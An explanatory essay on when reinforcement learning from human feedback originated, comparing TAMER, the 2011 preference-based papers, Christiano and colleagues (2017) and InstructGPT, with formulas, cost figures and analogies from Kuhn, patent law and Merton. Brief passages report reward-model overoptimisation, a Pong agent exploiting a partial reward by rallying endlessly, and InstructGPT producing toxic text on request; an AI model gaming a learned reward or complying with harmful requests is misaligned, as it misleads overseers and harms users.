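# Dating the origin of alignment techniques, and what it does to estimates of how fast ideas pay off

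## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what a lag measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to score well on a learned model of human judgements. It became widely known through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a comparison of safety methods, describes it as a default part of training many language models. RLHF began as an academic idea and ended up in commercial products, so it is a natural case for studying how long a new idea takes to lower the cost of making AI systems safe.

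How long RLHF took to pay off depends on when it began, and three years have a good claim. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, counts a 2008 system among the first to resemble the modern method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form to two independent papers from 2011. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 paper as its first source for the technique. If 2022 marks the first large use of RLHF, the lag was 14, 11 or 5 years. Someone who applies these lags to an idea published in 2026 will expect results around 2040, 2037 or 2031, depending only on which start date they chose for RLHF.

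### How RLHF works on a language model

A language model is a program that computes which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet. After this stage, it mostly just continues the text it is given. Lambert gives the example of two models prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had been through only this first stage, produced the name George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through RLHF and other training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

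The vocabulary for that further training comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward is a number for how good the result was. Lambert illustrates both with a thermostat keeping a room at 70°F. One possible policy is to turn the heater on whenever the temperature is below 70, and the reward is 1 while the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

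An engineer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody knows how to write a comparable formula for a helpful or considerate answer. RLHF instead uses a reward model, which learns from human feedback to predict how highly people would rate a behaviour. When RLHF is applied to a language model, the language model is the policy, the user's prompt is the situation, and the whole response is the action. The reward model assigns that response a single number.

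Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, a base model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used a three-step procedure that Lambert treats as the canonical recipe.

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons, which covered 33,000 prompts.
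3. The language model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring responses became more likely.

The third step used no human labels. The reward model replaced the contractors, so the language model could train on far more responses than people could read.

A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects the comparisons in the second step to the scores in the third. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

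P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the formula gives a probability of 1/1.37, or about 73 percent, that a person will prefer A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and a score of 2 does not show that a response is good.

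Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the model. In practice, the training program penalizes each comparison by minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. If people repeatedly picked B, training would bring the two scores together and then reverse their order.

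The comparisons are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. When they split the contractors into groups, reward models predicted the preferences of people who had supplied their training data with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of people in the group left out with 69.6 percent. A reward model is thus an approximation to the judgements of a particular set of people, and a policy that pursues its scores too hard can end up with responses that score well and that people dislike. To limit this, the researchers had the algorithm maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

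r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the first-step model assign to that response, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the first-step model.

### Start date, payoff date and safety cost

A technique's start date is when an analyst says it originated. Its payoff date is when the analyst says it started making safe or well-behaved systems measurably easier to build. The lag is the time from the start date to the payoff date. Both dates depend on the analyst's judgment because there is no official record of them like the filing date of a patent.

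Safety cost is the extra money, compute or labour needed to make a system acceptably safe, or the performance lost in doing so. Researchers also call it the alignment tax. LessWrong's wiki entry *alignment tax* warns that "tax" can mislead, since much of the cost does not consist of payments.

RLHF had most of these drawbacks. Lambert estimates that the data required a budget of $100,000 to $1 million, which kept many open research groups away from RLHF. The additional compute was small, though. Ouyang and colleagues report that the final training of their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, but the team recovered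 most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the third step.

In a more recent case involving labour, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

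In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the team behind InstructGPT, proposed a common unit for some of this, the extra compute a safer model needs each time it runs to match the performance of the unaligned one. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. He also makes what he calls a pretty rough guess that the whole development of InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as GPT-3. That is several times the share the compute figure suggests, partly because that figure covers a single training run and leaves out the researchers, the contractors and the failed attempts.

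Leike also counts time as a burden. The InstructGPT pipeline took about nine months the first time and later about three, because the team could reuse code and data. Developers have since begun to impose delays on themselves deliberately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slow model releases. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry.

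Because there are many kinds of cost, a payoff date is incomplete unless the analyst says which cost fell and compared with what. RLHF costs more than releasing GPT-3 unchanged. Lambert calls it far more costly than stopping after the first step, while Ouyang and colleagues call its cost modest compared with that of the original training. Their best evidence of a saving comes from comparing models of different sizes. Their contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. So for a developer who wants responses that people like, RLHF was much cheaper than a bigger model.

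Whether that counts as cheaper *safety* is less clear. According to the same paper, perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they mostly do what the user asks, even when the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. An analyst can use the paper to date the payoff if the measure is helpfulness, but needs a different date if the measure is resistance to misuse.

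### Why people estimate lags

The lag is useful for deciding how to divide money and people between steadily improving existing methods and searching for new concepts, which may produce nothing useful for years.

Ouyang and colleagues describe their own work as the first kind, and say its main advantage is that researchers can quickly see what works on current systems. They also concede that it does not address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. Leike goes further, writing that at some stage more capable models will not respond to the same techniques, because people will struggle to judge the answers they are supposed to compare. On that view, refining these techniques will eventually not be enough, and someone will need to have started on a replacement early enough to have it ready.

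How early new ideas need funding depends on how long they take to pay off. A funder might expect that, in ten years, systems will arrive that present methods cannot make safe. If new ideas take 5 years to pay off, an idea published today will be in use for the second half of that decade. If they take 11 or 14 years, it will arrive too late, and the funder would do better to spend on refinement, where Leike's fall from nine months to three shows that gains arrive much sooner. The funder's strategy can therefore depend on whether the origin of reinforcement learning from human feedback is dated to 2011 or 2017.

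However, a lag measures calendar time, not the effort a funder pays for. The forum post *a note about differential technological development* separates research that many people can do at once from research in which each step has to wait for the one before. Adding staff will shorten the first kind but barely shorten the second. The author thinks that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, needs plenty of both, and expects there to be only a handful of years for the sequential part once early general-purpose AI exists. A past lag of 14 years is bad news for the funder if the steps had to follow one another, but much less so if hardly anyone was working on the idea for most of that time. The two dates alone are not enough to tell which happened.

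Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI said the same day that its own pause in September had hurt its competitive position. Six weeks is about 2 percent of a five-year lag and less than 1 percent of a fourteen-year one. A delay of that length can help a team finish work on methods it already has, but by any of the three dates for RLHF, it is far too short for a new concept to get from first paper to use.

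## Three candidate starting points: 2008, 2011 and 2017

The InstructGPT version of RLHF combines six main parts: people as the source of the goal, comparisons, a reward model, reinforcement learning, deep neural networks (networks with many layers of adjustable units) and a language model. The works from 2008, 2011 and 2017 that people name as the origin of RLHF each have only some of these parts.

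### 2008: approval and disapproval in Tetris

In 2008, teaching a task to a computer agent (a program that chooses actions) usually meant programming it. Researchers had also tried advice and demonstration, but many advice systems required people to write the advice in code, and demonstrators had to be able to do the task themselves. With *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) let a trainer teach an agent just by watching it and signaling approval or disapproval, a method known as interactive shaping.

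They tested it on Tetris, a game in which four-block pieces fall into a grid and full rows disappear. For each piece, the agent picked a landing place from a list of legal ones. The trainer then sent a positive number, a negative number or nothing. The agent learned nothing from silence, since a silent trainer might be letting it play on.

The agent used these signals to learn to predict the trainer's reward. It described each placement by how the placement changed 22 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). Its prediction was a weighted sum of the changes:

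predicted reward = w₁Δf₁ + w₂Δf₂ + … + w₂₂Δf₂₂

After every signal, it corrected each weight in proportion to its error:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + α × (trainer's reward − predicted reward) × Δfᵢ

Here α is a small number that sets how fast the agent learns. Suppose α is 0.1, all the weights are zero, and the agent makes a placement that adds one hole and raises one column by two rows. It predicts a reward of 0, and the trainer sends −1. The weight on holes becomes −0.1 and the weight on that column's height becomes −0.2. For another placement with the same effects, the agent now predicts −0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.5, and it will choose any placement with a higher prediction over that one.

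The agent predicted the reward for every legal placement and chose the one with the highest, without considering later moves. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer had already considered a move's long-term consequences when judging it.

Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained TAMER agents. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone found only one earlier learning agent that came close at that stage. One version of it reached about 42 lines in its third game and then got worse, and the other needed 120 games to reach 50. The strongest autonomous methods learned nothing in their first 100 to 500 games but ended up far ahead. One, a genetic algorithm, reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. TAMER therefore saved a great deal of training time, but its peak was much lower. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*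 (Knox and Stone, 2009) reports the same average and adds that the trainers had practised for two runs before the one that counted, so by the third game they had more experience than the agents did.

Knox and Stone wrote in 2008 that their algorithm, TAMER, should not be seen as reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning algorithm is normally designed to maximise total future reward, whereas TAMER chose the action with the highest predicted immediate reward. In 2009 they considered giving the trainer's reward to a reinforcement learning algorithm, but called the added computation unnecessary because the trainer's signal was already a direct judgement of the behaviour.

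This difference from modern RLHF is real but smaller than it looks, because InstructGPT also received a single score for each action, which in its case was a whole response. A Tetris agent can score every option on a short list, but a prompt has too many possible responses to list. Ouyang and colleagues therefore needed an algorithm that would make high-scoring responses more likely without examining them all.

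The word "shaping" causes a similar confusion. Knox and Stone wrote in 2008 that TAMER does not rely on shaping, but a year later they used the word in a title. They explain the change in a footnote to the 2009 paper. In research on animal learning, shaping means rewarding successively better approximations of a behaviour, which TAMER does. In reinforcement learning, it more often means adding a reward to the one the environment supplies, whereas TAMER uses only the trainer's reward. Someone who dated techniques by keyword search could include TAMER in the history of RLHF or leave it out, depending on which paper they found.

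In their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone also tested a faster task, in which a simulated car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to judge single actions. They therefore assumed that each signal referred to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and spread the credit over the two or three actions in that window. Across 20 attempts, agents trained by people did better in total than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, though a well-tuned version of that algorithm caught up after the first five.

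Even TAMER had precursors. Knox and Stone describe Cobot, an agent in the online text world LambdaMOO, and a 2006 experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in a virtual kitchen. Both fed people's rewards directly into a reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither agent learned an explicit model of what people would reward. Knox and Stone presented such a model as their own addition, which let an agent keep acting sensibly after the trainer had left.

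### 2011: ranked behaviours and ranked actions

Three years later, two European groups separately proposed replacing numerical rewards with judgements that one option is better than another, which is the central idea of preference-based reinforcement learning. Their papers appeared in the same volume of proceedings, from a September 2011 conference in Athens. Neither group cited the other or TAMER.

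The first group, in Paris, worked on swarm robotics, the control of large numbers of small and possibly unreliable robots. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag argued that the usual ways of specifying a goal fail for swarms. An expert can hardly demonstrate the right behaviour by acting as one robot, and usually does not know what each robot should do for the swarm to succeed. But the expert can still watch two attempts and tell which came closer to the goal.

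In their method, the robot runs one candidate policy, and the expert places it in a ranking of all the policies seen so far. The program then fits a score to the ranking. To do this, it groups similar readings from the robot's sensors and motors into states, and describes each run by the share of time that the robot spent in each state. If μᵢ is that list of shares for run i, the score is a weighted sum, w · μᵢ. The program looks for small weights that satisfy

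w · μᵢ − w · μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ

whenever the expert ranked run i above run j. The preferred run should score at least one point more, and ξᵢⱼ is the shortfall when it does not, which the program tries to keep small. A ranking yields many such conditions. Thirty-nine runs, for instance, give 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 pairs.

An evolutionary search then uses the score to find the next candidate. It makes random changes to the robot's controller, a small neural network, and keeps the version that best combines a high score with unfamiliar behaviour. In one experiment, the search tried seven variants in each of ten rounds, so the robot ran about 70 policies for each one it showed the expert. Between rankings, the score substitutes for the expert's judgement, much as a reward model substitutes for contractors' judgement in RLHF.

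In a maze, the robot using the learned score reached the target area after an average of 39 demonstrations to the expert, compared with 140 when the search relied directly on the expert's preferences. In a second task, two robots had to explore an area while staying close together, and the learned score gave about a tenfold speed-up.

However, a program stood in for the human "expert" in these experiments. In the maze, it preferred whichever run got closer to the target or reached it sooner. In the two-robot task, it calculated preferences from how much ground the robots had covered together. Akrour and colleagues had designed the method for real robots without a simulator, but ran these tests in a simulator so that others could reproduce them. The figure of 39 demonstrations therefore shows how quickly the method learned from a consistent judge, and is weak evidence of how quickly it would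 learn from people, who often disagree, as InstructGPT's contractors did.

The second group, from the German universities of Marburg and Darmstadt, started from a different complaint, that numerical rewards can be arbitrary. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues cited an earlier study of cancer treatment that used a reward of −60 for a patient's death, a number they called rather arbitrary. A learner that needs only comparisons does not require such a number.

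Their learner compared individual actions rather than whole runs. From a given situation, a program simulated each available action several times, letting the current policy continue afterward, and averaged the results. If one action did significantly better than another, the program recorded a preference for it in that situation. The learner then built a model from these records to rank all the actions in any situation, using a separate small model for each pair of actions (136 pairs for 17 actions). The new policy chose the top-ranked action, and the cycle started again.

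Cheng and colleagues tested this on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley, with 3 to 17 possible actions. The older method they compared it with learned only from situations in which one action was clearly the best. As the number of actions grew, such situations became rarer and the older method succeeded less often. The new method's success rate stayed about the same because it could also learn from comparisons between two mediocre actions.

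They then returned to cancer treatment, with 1,000 simulated patients who received one of four doses each month for six months. A treatment counted as better if the patient survived only under that treatment. If the patient survived under both, the better treatment was the one whose highest toxicity and final tumour size were both no worse than the other's. When one did better on toxicity and the other on tumour size, the program recorded no preference. The learned policy offered a better trade-off than any random mixture of fixed doses.

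Here too, the program generated all the preferences, with none supplied by people. It derived them from simulated outcomes, and in the two control problems it used ordinary numerical rewards to do so. The learner went directly from preferences to a ranking of actions, without building a reward model. People appear in the paper only as a possible source of preferences.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and their two colleagues developed that possibility in a longer journal version, *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), using chess as an example. Commentators mark moves with symbols that run from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, so databases of annotated games already contain many non-numerical human judgements. They also distinguished their method, which learned to rank actions, from the Paris group's, which learned to rank whole policies.

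The Paris group changed its label for its work within a year. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues called their method direct policy learning and distinguished it from reinforcement learning. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) called its successor active preference-learning based reinforcement learning, and described the earlier framework as preference-based reinforcement learning too.

### 2017: short clips and deep reinforcement learning

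By 2017, reinforcement learning with deep networks had produced strong results in games, but a system often needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to judge all of it was unaffordable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out to cut the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude.

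A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and either chose the better clip, called them equal, or said they could not be compared. The researchers discarded pairs that could not be compared. An answer took three to five seconds on average. Judging whole clips also avoided the timing problem that Knox and Stone had with fast tasks, because the program did not have to infer which action the person meant.

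A deep network learned to give each moment of behaviour a reward. To predict the person's choice, Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards over each clip and put the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that Ouyang and colleagues later used for responses. They made an adjustment for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time:

P(person picks clip 1) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

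If the totals differ by 1, the formula gives about 71 percent instead of 73. The prediction never goes above 95 percent, however large the difference, so a single careless answer cannot cause a huge correction. The researchers also trained several reward models at once, averaged them, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They admitted that this way of choosing questions was crude and made results worse on some tasks.

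Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximize predicted reward. The agent produced new clips and people judged some of them, so the reward model improved while the agent was still learning. When the researchers instead collected judgements only at the start, the reward model for the video game Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal. The agent then learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally endlessly.

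To make sure the goal came only from people, Christiano and colleagues removed other clues to it. In many simulated tasks, for example, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, and the agent can learn from this that falling is bad, so they removed such endings.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human judgements per task usually performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 judgements each, were more mixed. The agent learned something in most of them, but in Qbert it never got past the first level with human feedback. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained with the same type of algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five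 hours of human time.

The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright by giving 900 judgements in less than an hour. Because the judgements came from the researchers themselves, the backflip is weaker evidence about untrained users than the main experiments, where contractors gave most of the judgements.

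Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgements took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for an Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that further savings in human labour would soon matter little, since the two costs were already similar. The paper is unusually relevant to questions about the cost of safety because it put a price on human oversight, although it concerned games and simulated robots.

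They wrote that the basic idea of learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it was not new, and that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as the Paris group's papers of 2012 and 2014. They took their way of asking for comparisons largely from a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, who had tested it only with artificial feedback. They noted that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings where an agent can learn good behaviour fairly quickly. They cited work on TAMER from 2009 onwards, but not the 2008 paper.

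Christiano and colleagues claimed scale as their new contribution. The Paris group's experiments had used hand-coded features and involved either continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom (four independent ways of moving) or small discrete tasks. Christiano and colleagues handled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and Atari games, without hand-coded features. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Paris group but used less than ten times as much human time, because judging a short clip is much quicker than judging a whole run.

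### The parts of RLHF in each work

The table compares these works with the InstructGPT version of RLHF. For the 2011 papers, it separates what the authors proposed from what they tested.

| Part | Knox and Stone, 2008 | Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Cheng and colleagues, 2011 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People as the sole source of the goal | Yes | Proposed; a rule replaced them in tests | Suggested; simulated outcomes replaced them in tests | Yes, in the runs with human feedback | Yes, through written examples and rankings |
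| Learned reward model | Yes, linear | Yes, a linear score for whole runs | No, a ranking of actions | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons | No, approval and disapproval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | No, highest immediate prediction | No, evolutionary search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep networks | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | No | No | No | Yes |

By the end of 2011, researchers had published each of the first four parts, but none of these three works combined all four. TAMER used real people and a reward model but no comparisons. The Paris group used comparisons and a learned score but tested them without people. The German group used comparisons and reinforcement learning but no reward model. Christiano and colleagues combined all four parts and added deep networks, so their column lacks only the language model.

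The table omits the works between 2011 and 2017, which makes 2017 look like a sharper break than it was. Christiano and colleagues named the Paris group's 2012 paper, not its 2011 one, as an example of the approach they followed, so someone who took their acknowledgement literally could date RLHF to 2012. They also mention a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues, who used real human feedback and reinforcement learning to train a prosthesis controller. That system learned only while a person was giving feedback, which would have taken far too much human time for an Atari game.

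The result also depends on which rows the table includes. The InstructGPT recipe included training to imitate written examples and a penalty for drift as well. Christiano and colleagues used neither, and started from an agent that acted at random. Adding rows for imitation and the penalty would give their column three gaps instead of one. If the table had rows only for human feedback and a learned reward model, TAMER would match InstructGPT on both.

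### How published histories date RLHF

Experts who know all this work still tell its history differently. Kaufmann and colleagues base their date of 2011 on two papers, the Paris and German ones. Lambert counts TAMER among the first similar approaches, but treats Christiano and colleagues' paper as the primary reference for RLHF. Christiano and colleagues listed ten earlier works on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, the oldest from 2011. They put Knox and Stone's work in a separate group, whose algorithms they considered less similar to their own.

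These accounts differ over how much of the later technique a work must contain to count as its beginning, not over who did what. Lambert, for example, recognises both an early related work and a main source without choosing between them. An analyst who needs a single start date has to make that choice, because the histories do not give one.

The technique's name does not help much in dating it either. Christiano and colleagues did not call their method RLHF in their 2017 paper. They mentioned experiments with "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback", but they were describing other people's work, including Knox and Stone's, and Knox and Stone had said their own algorithm was not reinforcement learning. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues were using "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as the name of an existing technique and citing the 2017 paper for it. The method therefore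 got its name some time between those two papers, well after most of the ideas in it had appeared.

Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the German paper and the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues that credits it, so the survey is not an outside judgement on that paper. This does not make the 2011 date wrong, since researchers often survey fields they helped to build and know the early papers better than most. But the German paper had neither human feedback nor a reward model. The survey also credits the Paris group, Akrour and colleagues, whose method is closer to modern RLHF because it learned a score from comparisons and then optimised it. The case for 2011 is stronger if it rests on their work.

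## What makes a work the origin of a technique

Published histories of RLHF give different origins because their authors apply different tests, often without stating them. At least five tests are reasonable, and each requires an analyst to decide what the adopted version of the technique is and what the technique's core idea is. For RLHF, the adopted version is the InstructGPT recipe, and the core idea is to learn a model of human judgements from feedback and choose behaviour that scores well on that model.

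| Criterion | The origin is the earliest work that... | Year for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | describes the core idea clearly enough for a skilled researcher to build it without further invention | 2008 |
| First working demonstration | shows the core idea doing its job in a real system, even if other parts are missing | 2008 |
| First full combination | puts every essential part of the adopted version into one working system | 2017, or 2019 if a language model is essential |
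| Earliest causal influence | contains the core idea and reached the makers of the adopted version, directly or through later works | 2011 |
| First alignment use | builds a system with the technique in order to make AI pursue what people intend | 2017 |

The criteria can give different origins for the same technique, as an invented case shows. Ana publishes a design in 2000 but never builds it. Ben, who has not read Ana, builds a crude version in 2003. Carla builds a complete one in 2006, but nobody reads her paper. Dev reads only Ben's paper and in 2010 builds the version that everyone adopts, because he wants a safer system. Ana has the first statement, Ben has the first demonstration and the earliest causal influence, Carla has the first full combination, and Dev has the first alignment use.

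### Why oxygen has no discovery date

Some historians doubt that a single date exists. In the chapter "Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries" of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued this using the history of oxygen, which at least three chemists could claim to have discovered.

Carl Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was the first of oxygen's claimed discoverers to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the gas. Joseph Priestley collected it in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance chemists then believed burning materials gave off. Antoine Lavoisier reported that same year that the gas was air itself, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents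 of the atmosphere. He still thought it contained caloric, the supposed matter of heat, an idea that remained in chemistry until the 1860s.

Kuhn concluded that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is. With oxygen, those two recognitions came years apart and were partly made by different people. Having the gas in a vessel can't be enough, because then everyone who ever bottled air would have discovered oxygen. Nor can discovery require a fully correct theory, since chemists used oxygen as a standard substance for decades before they had one. Leaving Scheele aside, Kuhn held that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774 and that someone had by 1777 or shortly after. He called any date within those limits arbitrary.

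His account of why the recognition took so long has a rough parallel in RLHF. Priestley and Lavoisier both tested the gas by a standard procedure, mixing two volumes of it with one of nitric oxide over water. The leftover volume was close to what ordinary air would leave, so they took the gas for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found almost nothing left over, a difference the usual proportions had hidden. Knox and Stone worked with Tetris, where the lists of legal moves are short, so they likewise saw no sign that a learned model of the trainer's reward might need reinforcement learning as well.

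In *Scientific Discovery*, Schindler defends most of Kuhn's account but points out that Kuhn never said how correct a discoverer's understanding has to be. Physicists credit J. J. Thomson with discovering the electron in 1897, although its wave-like properties were unknown until around 1927. Requiring no understanding at all gives a worse answer, because Johann Hittorf would then count as the electron's discoverer for observing cathode rays, which are streams of electrons, in 1869, and hardly anyone calls him that. An analyst of RLHF has the same difficulty deciding how much of the InstructGPT recipe an early work must contain to count as the technique's origin.

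Schindler also revives a distinction from another of Kuhn's papers. When theory comes before observation, the discovery has a fairly precise date. Physicists had described the Higgs boson in the 1960s, so they knew what they were looking for when experiments at CERN detected a Higgs-like particle in July 2012. They confirmed its essential properties by the following March. When observation comes first, the date is less precise because scientists need time to work out what they have seen.

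Schindler notes that Kuhn's examples are mainly natural kinds, things like oxygen that exist whether or not anyone knows of them. A technique does not exist until somebody makes it, so the argument about oxygen applies to RLHF only by analogy, and patent law is a closer guide.

### Conception and reduction to practice

For inventions claimed before 16 March 2013, American patent law gave priority to the first person to invent, not the first to file. Courts therefore had to date each invention, which they treated as two events. The US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners still sets out the rules, in *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024).

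Conception happens when an inventor forms in their mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", including every feature at issue. The idea must be clear enough that a skilled person could carry it out without extensive experiments or further inventive skill. In one case, a court found no conception because the inventor only hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size, and had no firm basis for expecting it. But the inventor need not know that the invention will work. A draft patent application that set out doses and forms of the drug AZT for treating AIDS was good evidence of conception, whether or not the inventors believed the treatment would succeed.

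Reduction to practice happens when the inventor builds a version that has every element of the disputed invention and works for its intended purpose, even if it isn't good enough to sell. Filing an adequate patent application also counts, but publishing an article does not. For both conception and reduction to practice, the inventor must recognise at the time what the invention is, so someone who produces it by accident without noticing gets no credit.

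The first-statement criterion comes from patent law's test for conception, and the first-full-combination criterion comes from its test for reduction to practice. The first-working-demonstration criterion is looser than either legal test, because a system can count even if it lacks parts of the eventual technique.

Under the two looser criteria, RLHF begins with TAMER. Knox and Stone's 2008 paper described a learned model of human reward and tested it with nine trainers, so the first statement and first demonstration date from the same year. This assumes that learning from comparisons isn't the core idea. If it is, the first statement moves to 2011, with the work of Akrour and colleagues.

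Dating the first demonstration of that narrower idea is harder, because the Paris group intended a human expert to judge but used a program instead in their simulated maze. Patent courts accepted laboratory tests that did not reproduce every condition of use, as long as evidence tied the test to the intended setting. A strict analyst would require people to supply the comparisons, as they did for Christiano and colleagues in 2017. By that standard, the first demonstration came no later than 2017, and it would be earlier if someone tested a comparison-based system on people between 2011 and 2017.

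The date of the full combination depends on how the analyst describes the invention. Patent lawyers handled the same problem by writing a "count", a formal description of the invention in dispute, and the inventor had to satisfy every limitation in it. If the count for RLHF lists people, comparisons, a reward model, reinforcement learning and deep networks, the date is 2017. Adding a language model makes it later. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the language-model branch of RLHF to a 2018 work by Leike and colleagues on how learned reward models might scale. They identify its first application to large language models as a 2019 system by Ziegler and colleagues, in which people chose among four pieces of generated text. The branch was thus conceived separately and reduced to practice a year later.

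Another legal rule supports the later dates. In some unpredictable areas of chemistry and biology, courts held that an invention is not conceived until it works, because nobody can form a definite idea of something whose behaviour they can't foresee. Machine learning is somewhat unpredictable too. The endless Pong rallies that Christiano and colleagues saw would have been hard to predict from a written description of the method. An analyst who counts machine learning among the unpredictable fields should ignore statements on paper and use the date of a working system. This doesn't affect TAMER, which worked in 2008, but it considerably weakens the case for 2011.

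### Independent discovery and causal influence

The 2011 papers from Paris and Germany are an example of multiple discovery, which is common in science. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the historical record contains thousands of cases in which scientists made similar discoveries independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 in 1922. The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. Merton pointed out that writers had themselves been arriving at this explanation independently for at least a century and a half, and that Francis Bacon had set down parts of it 350 years earlier.

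Merton had put the claim more strongly in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as holding that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. Part of the evidence is Henry Cavendish's work. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

In the two 2011 papers, both groups replaced numerical rewards with comparisons, but one compared whole policies and the other compared single actions. This is clearly a multiple discovery if the technique is defined as using comparisons instead of numerical rewards, but two separate inventions if the definition includes what is compared.

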